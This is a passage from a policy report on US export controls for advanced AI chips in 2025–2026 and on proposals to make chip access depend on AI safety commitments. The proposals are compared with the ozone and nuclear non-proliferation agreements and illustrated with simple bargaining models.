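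The UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain got permission for the same number of chips on the same day, so the two countries' terms looked alike at first. They diverged in July 2026, when the UAE became the first Arab country in the US export category for trusted partners (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*), while Saudi buyers still needed licences.

Washington probably benefited from bargaining with the Gulf states separately. A supplier facing two rival customers can ask each for more, because neither wants to be the one that refuses. A joint Gulf negotiation might have won equal access for every member, or lower investment demands. The Gulf states never tried one, so it's hard to say how much they lost. The UAE may have lost nothing, because it had more to offer than its neighbours and would have had to share the benefits of a joint deal with them.

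Separate deals also left the region without any common checks. Each government has promised good behaviour only to Washington, so Saudi Arabia has no right to inspect an Emirati data centre or to complain if the UAE lets chips be diverted. This suits the United States, which is worried about smuggling to China, but Gulf states would have to start almost from nothing if they wanted an agreement to restrain one another.

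### The November 2026 rule

By 2026 a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. BIS tried to limit this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone sending advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit equals the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

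WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new limit notably low and says the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But the two limits measure different things, because the Diffusion Rule limited what a customer could import in a year, while the new one limits how much computing power a data centre can provide to companies from the listed countries.

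Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites that work as one, because BIS adds up the sites' power. Using an intermediary doesn't avoid it either, since a data centre that rents chips to a Singaporean company may still need a licence if that company is training models for a Chinese one. The exporter has to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't say, the exporter has to resolve its doubts before shipping. The main exception is for systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, which the exporter has to report to BIS.

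The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre that was serving such customers before publication has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may face future export restrictions.

BIS may have trouble enforcing this threat. It earlier advised that supplying computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it asked Congress for a law that would let it restrict remote access, which Congress hasn't passed. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. An operator that expects a court to share those doubts has less reason to turn Chinese customers away.

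The same rule creates the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says BIS thinks these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. It also describes $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, so an American data centre in Malaysia can keep expanding while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence.

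Holland & Knight list the UAE alongside these five countries, but its position changed little. Both the July and November rules keep a licence requirement for the UAE and exempt approved buyers.

By Baldwin's test of expectations, the UAE got a reward in July and kept it in November, while the five countries face a threat. BIS will consider each country's export controls and help with enforcement when it decides on licences. A government can therefore improve its companies' chances of getting licences by policing diversion, but for now it would only regain what it had a month earlier. BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or blacklisting.

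Malaysia's conduct suggests that threats of this kind have some effect. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later Malaysia began to require permits for anyone re-exporting American AI chips. In November 2026, days before BIS released its rule, the Malaysian trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia had other reasons to act, including embarrassment over smuggling reports, but the timing in 2025 is unlikely to be a coincidence. These were also fairly small concessions, since a permit system costs the government little and its data centres would lose much more by turning away Chinese customers.

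### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

In December 2025, the United States also launched Pax Silica, a group of technology partners meant to secure the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries signed the founding declaration, according to the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій*, while the UAE and the Netherlands attended without signing. The declaration called reliable supply chains indispensable to economic security and criticised unfair market practices, but did not name China.

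On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other members: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. VOA (2026) reports that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security, and to protect infrastructure such as ports and computer networks. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups.

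Although the declaration looks like a set of shared principles, members may have signed it in the hope of better access to American technology. If so, the reward has been unreliable. A day after Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, signed the new declaration, BIS released the rule that put Singaporean companies under a licence requirement. Israel is also a founding member, but its chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status that makes it easier to have advanced chips manufactured. Qatari buyers still needed licences. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia could buy advanced chips freely before Pax Silica existed, so membership brought them no new access.

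The UAE got better access to chips after joining, but BIS attributed this to the country's military help, investment and export controls. Membership therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for getting chips. Governments that notice this will value membership for other reasons, such as joint projects or good relations with Washington.

Members may still turn the declaration into firmer commitments. At the San Francisco meeting, they discussed five possible working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI, and what these could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). So far, they have announced no inspections and no penalty for a member that allows chips to be diverted.

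### Why China bought few H200s

In January 2026 the United States began to allow some sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Until then, officials had refused licences for such sales by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exporters that met a long list of conditions.

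Sales to China could not exceed half of what the exporter had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips were no more powerful than the application claimed. The buyer could not use the chips for military purposes and had to keep forbidden customers from renting them. Companies that rented out the chips also had to promise not to share model weights trained on them with any undisclosed party unless BIS agreed.

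These conditions bound exporters and buyers but required no promises from the Chinese government, so the sales were not a test of whether Beijing would accept restraint in exchange for chips. They do show how much China wanted the chips on American terms. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

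A substitute weakens a reward because the state compares the offer with what it can get elsewhere. In the earlier example, a trusted giver's reward of 10 gave the state an average advantage of 5 for complying, which exceeded the 4 it gave up by doing so. Suppose domestic chips can now provide 6 of those 10 units of value whether or not the state complies. American chips are as good as before but add only 4, so the advantage falls to 2 and the state no longer complies.

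Orders may also have been low because the Chinese government did not want companies to buy the chips, even if the companies wanted them. In the newsletter *Pax Silica*, Turner relays a Reuters report that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but that deliveries were still stalled in mid-May 2026. The reasons given were American conditions and pressure from Beijing to depend less on foreign chips. Companies are unlikely to seek approval for chips they have no use for, so this suggests that the Chinese government was the main obstacle, though a second-hand account can't prove it.

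The conditions may also have put buyers off. A Chinese cloud company had to let the exporter give BIS a list of certain remote customers and describe the physical security of its data centre. Price may have mattered too. PolicyRisk's *President Adjusts Import Rules for Semiconductors to Protect U.S. Security* explains that since January 2026 the United States has charged a 25 percent duty on imports of some advanced chips, with exemptions for several uses inside the country. H200s come from Taiwan and had to pass through an American laboratory on the way to China, so they would probably have incurred the duty. Until the November rule, a Chinese developer could also rent newer chips in Southeast Asia and answer fewer questions.

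Buyers also had reason to doubt that the supply would last. In April 2025 the US government had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and three months later it reversed that decision. A company that builds its software around American chips risks losing its supply if the policy changes again. That risk would discourage orders even if China had no chips of its own.

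Beijing probably acted mainly out of a wish for independence. If Chinese chips are years behind, as Bessent says, they can't yet match the H200 for most buyers, and the government must be accepting worse chips now to avoid depending on the United States later. Earlier American restrictions gave it much of its reason to do so. Using chips as leverage can therefore weaken that leverage, at least against a country large enough to build its own chip industry. The UAE and Malaysia have no prospect of building one, although they could one day buy from China.

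### What the recipients promised

The texts behind these arrangements cover at length where chips go and who uses them, but include very little about whether the models trained on those chips are safe.

| Arrangement | Benefit | Main conditions | Checking | Closest promise to model safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | More chips than the national cap | Secure data centres and limits on where chips went | Reports to BIS | Protecting model weights |
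| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Investment and licensed chips | Removing Chinese equipment, security rules | Largely by Microsoft | A commitment on "responsible AI" |
| Gulf authorisations, 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | Security and reporting, plus Emirati investment in America | Reports to the Commerce Department | None announced |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Chips without a licence for approved buyers | A place on the approved list | A US officer working with local authorities | None |
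| H200 rule, January 2026 | Licensed sales to China | No military use, customer checks, a limit on volume | An American laboratory and BIS | Limits on who receives model weights |
| November 2026 rule | Continued supply of chips | A licence for large rentals to Chinese companies | Customer checks and reports | None |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation and perhaps better access | Joint work against theft and smuggling | None announced | A proposed group on AI security |

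The G42 agreement comes closest to an exception. The agreement's commitment to "responsible AI" could cover testing models for dangerous capabilities, but it could equally mean avoiding biased or offensive answers. Microsoft and G42 have not published the full text, so outsiders can't tell which was meant or whether anyone checked compliance.

Security promises have some value for safety. Guarding model weights can stop a criminal group from copying a dangerous model, and a data centre operator that knows its customers could notice someone planning an attack. However, none of the published conditions requires a developer to test a model before release, report an accident or stop a training run, so a developer could meet every condition in the table and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

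The November rule might reduce danger in a different way, by making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models abroad. This would be a gain if having fewer frontier developers means less risk. But the gain would come from denying chips to companies that had made no promises, and it could disappear as China's own chips improve.

The United States has used access to AI chips mainly to keep them from China, attract investment and reward military partners, and it has often got at least part of what it wanted. G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers, the UAE put money into American data centres, and Malaysia tightened its permits. Governments that will do this much for chips might also agree to test models or report incidents. Nobody has yet made a large supply of chips depend on such commitments, although several researchers have proposed it.

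## Proposals to reward AI safety commitments, and the ozone and nuclear agreements behind them

Most proposals to reward AI safety commitments resemble one of two older agreements. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nearly every country gave up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Poorer members got money to help them switch, and members limited trade with countries that stayed out. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members promised countries that gave up nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy. Most scholars consider both agreements successful, but they disagree about how much the rewards contributed to that success.

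### The ozone fund and the trade limits

At first, the Montreal Protocol offered developing countries little more than extra time. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could start their cuts ten years later than rich countries. China and India still stayed out. They had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer, and they expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy fridges that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals involved. If they had kept building CFC factories, they could eventually have cancelled out other countries' cuts.

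The protocol also put pressure on countries outside it. From 1990, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. In 1993 they also stopped exporting them to non-members and began to refuse imports of products that contained CFCs, such as fridges. Restrictions like these affect outsiders more as membership grows, because outsiders can still trade among themselves but have few partners left once most large markets have joined.

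In June 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to set up a fund for developing countries. They planned to spend $160 million over the first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined the ozone agreement. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. Governments made the fund permanent in 1992 and agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

The fund paid the extra costs of switching to other chemicals, such as the cost of new equipment for a fridge factory. It therefore worked mainly by making compliance cheap, and left the recipients little profit. The London text also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money arriving, so donors who did not pay would have little ground to object if recipients did not comply. The fund did not pay for everything countries requested. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*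 (DeSombre, 2000) recounts how the committee of 14 governments that ran the fund rejected every work programme put forward at its third meeting, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped.

The effects of the money and the trade limits are hard to separate because both began within a span of about three years. The order of events helps a little, since China and India had known about the trade limits since 1987 but joined only after the London meeting. The threat of the limits alone had not persuaded them, though most of the limits had yet to take effect. The trade limits probably mattered more to South Korea, which exported large numbers of cars and electrical goods and joined in 1992.

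Rich countries' cooperation needs another explanation, since they were paying into the fund. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch find that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explain most of the variation in how much countries cut CFCs in the late 1980s. They conclude that the cuts are consistent with each country acting alone in its own interest. But their evidence predates the fund, so it doesn't show whether money later led China and India to join.

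DeSombre also stresses industry's role. American companies already faced domestic limits on CFCs and expected stricter ones, so they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. Some were also developing substitutes they hoped to sell abroad. AI developers might likewise support rules that bind their competitors, but a developer that cancels a training run has no substitute to sell.

Breaches of the Montreal Protocol were also easier to detect than a secret training run would be. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air samples from South Korea and Japan. They did not need to enter a Chinese factory to discover the problem. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down.

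### Nuclear help for nuclear restraint

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the NPT should stop nuclear weapons technology from reaching new countries. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would permanently divide the world into those allowed to have them and those forbidden to. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the superpowers had to take the objectors seriously because an American intelligence estimate had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the text from late 1967, and Article IV now commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

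The historian Swango denies that the treaty was a trade of this kind. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that joined, and that it also shared nuclear technology with some that stayed out. A benefit that non-members can also get gives countries little reason to join. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still necessary to win other countries' approval for the treaty. They also cite Gibbons, who found that suppliers attached more conditions to their help after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and that the prospect of help then persuaded some countries to join. The reward therefore seems to have become a real incentive to join only several years after the treaty was signed.

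India's test also showed that the reward itself could help a country build a bomb. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Civilian help gives a country trained staff and equipment, which make a weapons programme cheaper if its leaders later want one.

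In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received the aid most useful for making a bomb, which is aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, including making and reprocessing reactor fuel.

Critics object that the desire for weapons may come before the aid. A government that secretly wants a bomb has reason to ask for reactors and training, so countries seeking weapons would tend to receive more aid even if aid had no effect. Both studies also rely on a small number of cases, because few countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that civilian programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because they make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a country more to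 lose from sanctions.

Fuhrmann also found that countries in the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. This is consistent with his main finding, since aid could make weapons easier to build while the treaty made governments less willing to build them. States that join may also be the ones that never wanted weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could probably build them, so civilian aid has not led to the rapid spread that many people feared in the 1960s. Alliances that promise nuclear protection are part of the reason.

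### Disputed delivery in North Korea

The 1994 nuclear agreement between the United States and North Korea suffered from bad timing, and each side had reason to complain about what the other delivered.

| Promise | What happened by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium facilities | It kept them frozen, with inspectors present, until December 2002 |
| North Korea takes steps to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment | It secretly acquired enrichment technology |
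| The United States arranges 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | North Korea received most of it, but often late |
| The United States arranges two reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete for them in August 2002 |
| Both sides move towards normal relations | Washington eased some sanctions in 2000, but the two countries never exchanged ambassadors |

American officials considered the enrichment programme a clear breach. North Korea denied having one and complained that the reactors were years late. Both complaints had some basis. North Korea would probably have been wary of giving up the option of building nuclear weapons even if the reactors had arrived on time, but the delays made American promises less believable.

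The agreement made the delays worse by tying inspections to construction. North Korea had to let inspectors investigate its past plutonium production only once a significant part of the reactor project was complete, before the most sensitive parts arrived. This protected the United States from giving North Korea a working reactor if it had cheated, but it meant that construction delays also delayed inspections. An AI agreement that made inspections wait for a new data centre would have the same flaw. It would be safer to deliver chips in small batches and inspect before each delivery.

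### Chips for states that regulate safety

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement modelled loosely on the NPT. Members would regulate their own frontier AI developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other members, and keep chips and large-scale cloud computing away from countries that might undercut the rules. O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, thought the United States and its allies could lead such an agreement because they accounted for more than 90 percent of the value in the chip supply chain.

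Each part supports the others. The shared benefits would compensate a country for business it might lose by regulating its developers. Control of chips would stop companies from escaping the rules by moving abroad. Experts from an international body would inspect members, members would assess one another, and a country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

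O'Keefe admits nobody yet knows how to verify such an agreement at an acceptable cost. He also sees a problem if governments build frontier models themselves, because it is harder to get a government to restrain its own military project than to regulate a company. If China builds an independent chip industry, he thinks the agreement would be much weaker unless China joined.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a more detailed plan for restricting chips. An international AI agency would set safeguards and check whether countries followed them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would then refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced chips to countries that did not comply. A country could regain access by changing its conduct, as in O'Keefe's plan.

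Belfield would build this up in steps:

1. Chip makers and large buyers record who owns each advanced chip. He thinks reports from only six companies could be enough to start a register.
2. Auditors visit data centres at random to see whether the chips are where the register says.
3. Manufacturers add features that help to confirm a chip's location or let someone disable it remotely.
4. Members make chip exports depend on a country's safety rules.

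An inspector's computer can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the computer. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a poor connection could also cause the delay. The check doesn't show what the chip is doing.

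Belfield's best argument for using chips as a reward is that buyers must keep replacing them to stay near the frontier. But he acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power that frontier models need.

Washington has also given away some of the reward since these proposals appeared. Approved buyers in the UAE no longer need licences, so the UAE would now see a testing requirement as a threat. The requirement would have worked better before July 2026, as part of an offer.

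### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also proposes making access to foreign markets depend on safety. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than individual companies, for having adequate rules and enforcing them. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

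Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's regulator doesn't. A government that wants its airlines to fly there therefore has a reason to inspect their planes properly, even though no international body can order it to.

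Under this system, national regulators would oversee developers in their own countries, and the international body would check the regulators. This would reduce the risk that foreign inspectors steal a company's secrets. The body could also inspect companies directly for poorer countries that lack the staff to do so.

Members still have to punish a country that breaks the rules, and each may prefer to leave this to the others. Suppose ten countries with large markets have joined, and an uncertified country offers them cheap AI services. If one member keeps buying, it gets the cheap services while the other nine do the punishing. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept buying would then lose its own certificate, and with it free access to the other nine markets. It could keep its certificate without enforcing the rules only if it got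 the international rules changed.

This arrangement could also collapse quickly. If one of the largest markets left, the remaining members would lose valuable trade by shutting it out, and some might leave too. Trager and colleagues accept that losing a few key markets could start such a cascade. They also exclude military AI from the scheme, so a government could keep its certificate while its armed forces built a dangerous model.

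The import ban would be harder to enforce for AI than the ozone rules were for fridges. A customs officer can test a fridge for CFCs, but can't tell by inspecting a car whether its engineers used a certified AI model or a forbidden one. Enforcement would be harder still for models with openly published weights, because a company can run a copy on its own computers without telling anyone. The ban would work best against large online services, whose providers are easy to identify.

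Trager and colleagues cite a review that found treaties enforced through trade or finance laws were the most likely to achieve their aims. This may be partly because governments accept such enforcement only when they already agree on the aim. Much of the pressure in their plan is also closer to a threat than a reward, since certified countries would mainly keep access to markets they already had.

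### Sharing technology so that others don't race

Both the chip agreement and the certification plan need a way to exclude countries that refuse. In a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager suggest that a leading country facing a rival it can't exclude could offer to share some of its technology if the rival stops trying to overtake it.

They test this with a mathematical model of two states, one of which starts ahead. In each round, a state can spend 1 unit on research, which might produce a discovery but might also cause an accident that hurts both. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains something in every later round, and the loser loses something.

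Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends and the states go back to racing.

In one example, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery each round, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one. A state researching alone would therefore need 25 rounds on average to reach it. A discovery that only the leader has is worth 0.9 a round to the leader, but once the leader shares it, each state gets 0.45. The leader accepts this loss because it no longer risks being overtaken, and because the laggard stops causing accidents that would lower each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 a round. The laggard no longer spends 1 a round on research and keeps receiving new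 technology.

Whether both accept depends on the gap between them:

| Laggard's distance behind | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| Two discoveries | Accepts the deal | Would share | Deal |
| Three or more | Accepts the deal | Prefers not to share | Race |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind thinks it might win, while a leader that is three ahead isn't worried enough to share. In this example, the payoff is 1 a round for winning and −4 for losing. If the payoff for losing is only −1, the leader won't share however far ahead it is, because it has less to fear from a race. The stakes therefore have to be high for this kind of deal to work. With other numbers, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything.

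Sharing technology can sustain an agreement when payments can't. If the leader pays the laggard to stop researching, the gap grows with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to race, so the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal while it still has a chance of winning. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. In other cases in the model, only money works, for example when the leader would lose too much by sharing.

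Stafford and Trager also find that the deal can hold without verification. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, but the laggard may still decide not to cheat because research is expensive and an accident would expose it. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new may look as if it is cheating.

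These results offer limited reassurance about real rivals. In each version of the model, only one side's conduct is hidden, whereas the United States and China would both have doubts about the other. The model shows that deals are possible for some combinations of numbers, but nobody knows whether the real numbers are among them. It also assumes that states can count discoveries, but two governments might argue for months about whether a training method was a major discovery or a minor one.

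The most demanding assumption is that the laggard accepts losing. The leader keeps working towards transformative AI and is certain to reach it first, and the laggard then suffers a loss in every round. The NPT required non-nuclear states to accept something similar, but the nuclear powers already had the bomb, and many non-nuclear states had allies to protect them. China has no powerful ally that would protect it from the United States.

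### What a leader can share without spreading danger

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen other countries' access to AI's economic or social benefits, with or without conditions. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper by Clare, Manning and Dennis for the research organisation GovAI, divides it into sharing resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. The paper lists encouraging countries to adopt safety standards as one of several motives.

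The options differ in what a recipient could keep if it broke its promise:

| Benefit | Can the giver take it back? | Risk of spreading dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments only | Low, unless the recipient spends it on frontier AI |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, almost at once | Moderate, since the giver can filter and record requests |
| Computing time in the giver's data centres | Yes | Moderate, if the giver can tell what customers are training |
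| Chips | Future deliveries only | High in large numbers |
| Training for engineers | No | Depends on what they learn |
| Model weights | No | Highest for a frontier model |

Model weights are a poor reward for a safety commitment, because a country that has copied them can keep using them after breaking its commitment. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that openly released models can't be contained, and that others can retrain them to get around their safeguards. Giving the weights privately to one government would be less risky, but the giver would have to trust that government's security as well as its intentions.

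The nuclear studies suggest choosing benefits that are only distantly related to the dangerous use. Help with diagnosing disease or forecasting harvests would do little for a country that wanted to build a frontier model. Clare and colleagues also think that defensive tools carry fewer risks than most other benefits. Sharing even these tools requires care, because software that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network so that engineers can fix them could also help someone attack the network.

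The benefits that are safest to share may not be attractive enough. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that access to advanced models is getting cheaper. A government won't give up much for something its companies can get anyway. This pushes the giver towards rarer benefits, such as frontier chips, which are also more dangerous to share.

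O'Keefe wants benefits that a country can't keep after breaking the agreement. Access to a model over the internet would qualify, since the giver can switch it off, but the recipient has to trust the giver not to do so during an unrelated dispute. Under Stafford and Trager's deal, by contrast, the laggard keeps the technology it has received, so the leader has to keep treating it well. A weak country may accept a reward that the giver can withdraw, but a rival is unlikely to give up its own programme for one.

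### Who decides what access is for

Critics worry that conditions on AI access would leave poorer countries serving rich countries' priorities. A government that relied on American models for its hospitals might have to support American positions on chip controls as well as model safety. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that competition between the United States and China makes this more likely, because each can use AI the way it uses foreign aid. They also point out that poorer countries have often supplied genetic material for medical research without getting a fair share of the resulting products.

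O'Keefe proposes that the countries receiving benefits should lead in defining them and help shape the whole agreement from the start. The nuclear and ozone agreements show that this is possible. Non-nuclear states refused the first draft of the NPT and won a promise of peaceful nuclear technology. Developing countries hold half the seats on the ozone fund's committee. Since the London meeting, changes to the timetable for phasing out chemicals have also needed separate majorities of developed and developing members.

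In both agreements, though, the rich countries needed the others' consent. China and India could have ruined the ozone agreement, and several non-nuclear states could have built a bomb. A poor country with no data centres and no AI developers has much less to bargain with. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with large markets, such as India, could help smaller countries by demanding better terms. But India might prefer to bargain for itself, as the UAE did.

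Another reply is that refusing conditions wouldn't end a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. If it can't make its own chips, it has to buy them, and the supplier can already attach whatever conditions it likes. A published agreement that limited those conditions to specific safety risks would protect the country more than a private deal. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, aims to share AI's economic gains and help countries develop technical skills while preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. A country with more expertise could also judge for itself whether a safety condition was reasonable.

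### An offer to a country that hosts data centres

Malaysia hosts many data centres but has no frontier AI developer. The United States could offer to license 20,000 advanced chips a year for Malaysian-owned data centres, well above what they could expect under the current rule. In return, Malaysia would require its data centres to identify large customers, report serious incidents and admit inspectors. The data centres would also have to refuse any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the developer had agreed to independent testing before release.

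The threshold matters because even one year's chips could support a large training run. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 20,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five months. Newer chips would be faster. The reward therefore increases the danger the agreement is meant to control, and would make little sense without inspections.

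Delivering the chips in yearly batches would give Malaysia a continuing reason to comply. Suppose each batch is worth 3 units to Malaysia after subtracting the burden of the conditions, and secretly serving a forbidden customer would earn it 5. Inspectors catch half of all cheating, and a country they catch gets no more chips. With four batches still to come, cheating would lose Malaysia an average of 6, more than the 5 it would gain, so it complies, but with three to come, the average loss would be 4.5, so it cheats. The United States would have to keep extending the agreement so that Malaysia always had at least four batches to come.

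A small host is easier to persuade than a rival because it gives up less. Malaysia would lose some customers, but it wouldn't abandon a technology its security depended on. The United States would not be strengthening a dangerous competitor, and it could limit the number of chips to make sure. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends similar caution in the Gulf, where it wants secure data centres with safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power.

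The offer could still fail. Because of the exemption for American-owned data centres, Malaysia could keep attracting them without promising anything about safety. Its government might also ask why it should accept testing rules that the UAE did not have to. Malaysia would also want assurance that a new American administration would not cancel the licences. A contract that let independent inspectors decide whether Malaysia had complied would help, but no contract can fully prevent a government from changing its export rules.

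### An offer to a rival developer

Suppose instead that the United States wants China to stop training its most advanced models. Paying China to stop could in theory leave both better off. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the report, each state gets 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the United States raced alone and paid China 2, each would get 2. But once China had fallen too far behind, the United States could stop paying and keep all 4, as in Stafford and Trager's model.

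A larger payment wouldn't solve this, because China's main fear would be that the United States might gain a decisive military advantage, and money would do little to help a government that could no longer defend itself. The United States would also hesitate to give a rival money or chips, for the reasons Drezner describes.

Mutual restraint protects China from the United States racing ahead, which money can't do. Each state gets 3 in the same table, and neither has to pay the other. Both keep their engineers and data centres, so each can resume training if the other cheats. This preserves the threat that makes Stafford and Trager's deal work, without asking either side to accept defeat. The United States would get the same protection from China, but as the leader it would have more reason to think it could win without a deal.

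Either state could still get 4 by training secretly while the other held back, and a threat to retaliate is useless if the cheating state wins before anyone notices. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of detecting a secret training programme. If the cheating state needs a year to gain a decisive lead, the chance of catching it in time is 93 percent. If it needs only three months, the chance falls to 49 percent. Whether the same inspections are good enough therefore depends on how quickly a state could gain a decisive lead by cheating.

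Inspections could also make a race more dangerous by revealing how capable each side is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a different model to show that states have less reason to take risks if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but may take more if they learn that they are close. Inspectors might therefore check only that a data centre is idle, without measuring how good each side's models are.

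The two governments could begin with their largest data centres, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Each would stop training runs above an agreed size for a few months and let the other check that it had. A short pause would limit both what an honest government could lose and how much safety it could gain. If the pause had a fixed end date, both sides might use the time to collect chips and prepare larger runs. They would need to agree beforehand what safety evidence would allow training to resume, and who would judge it.
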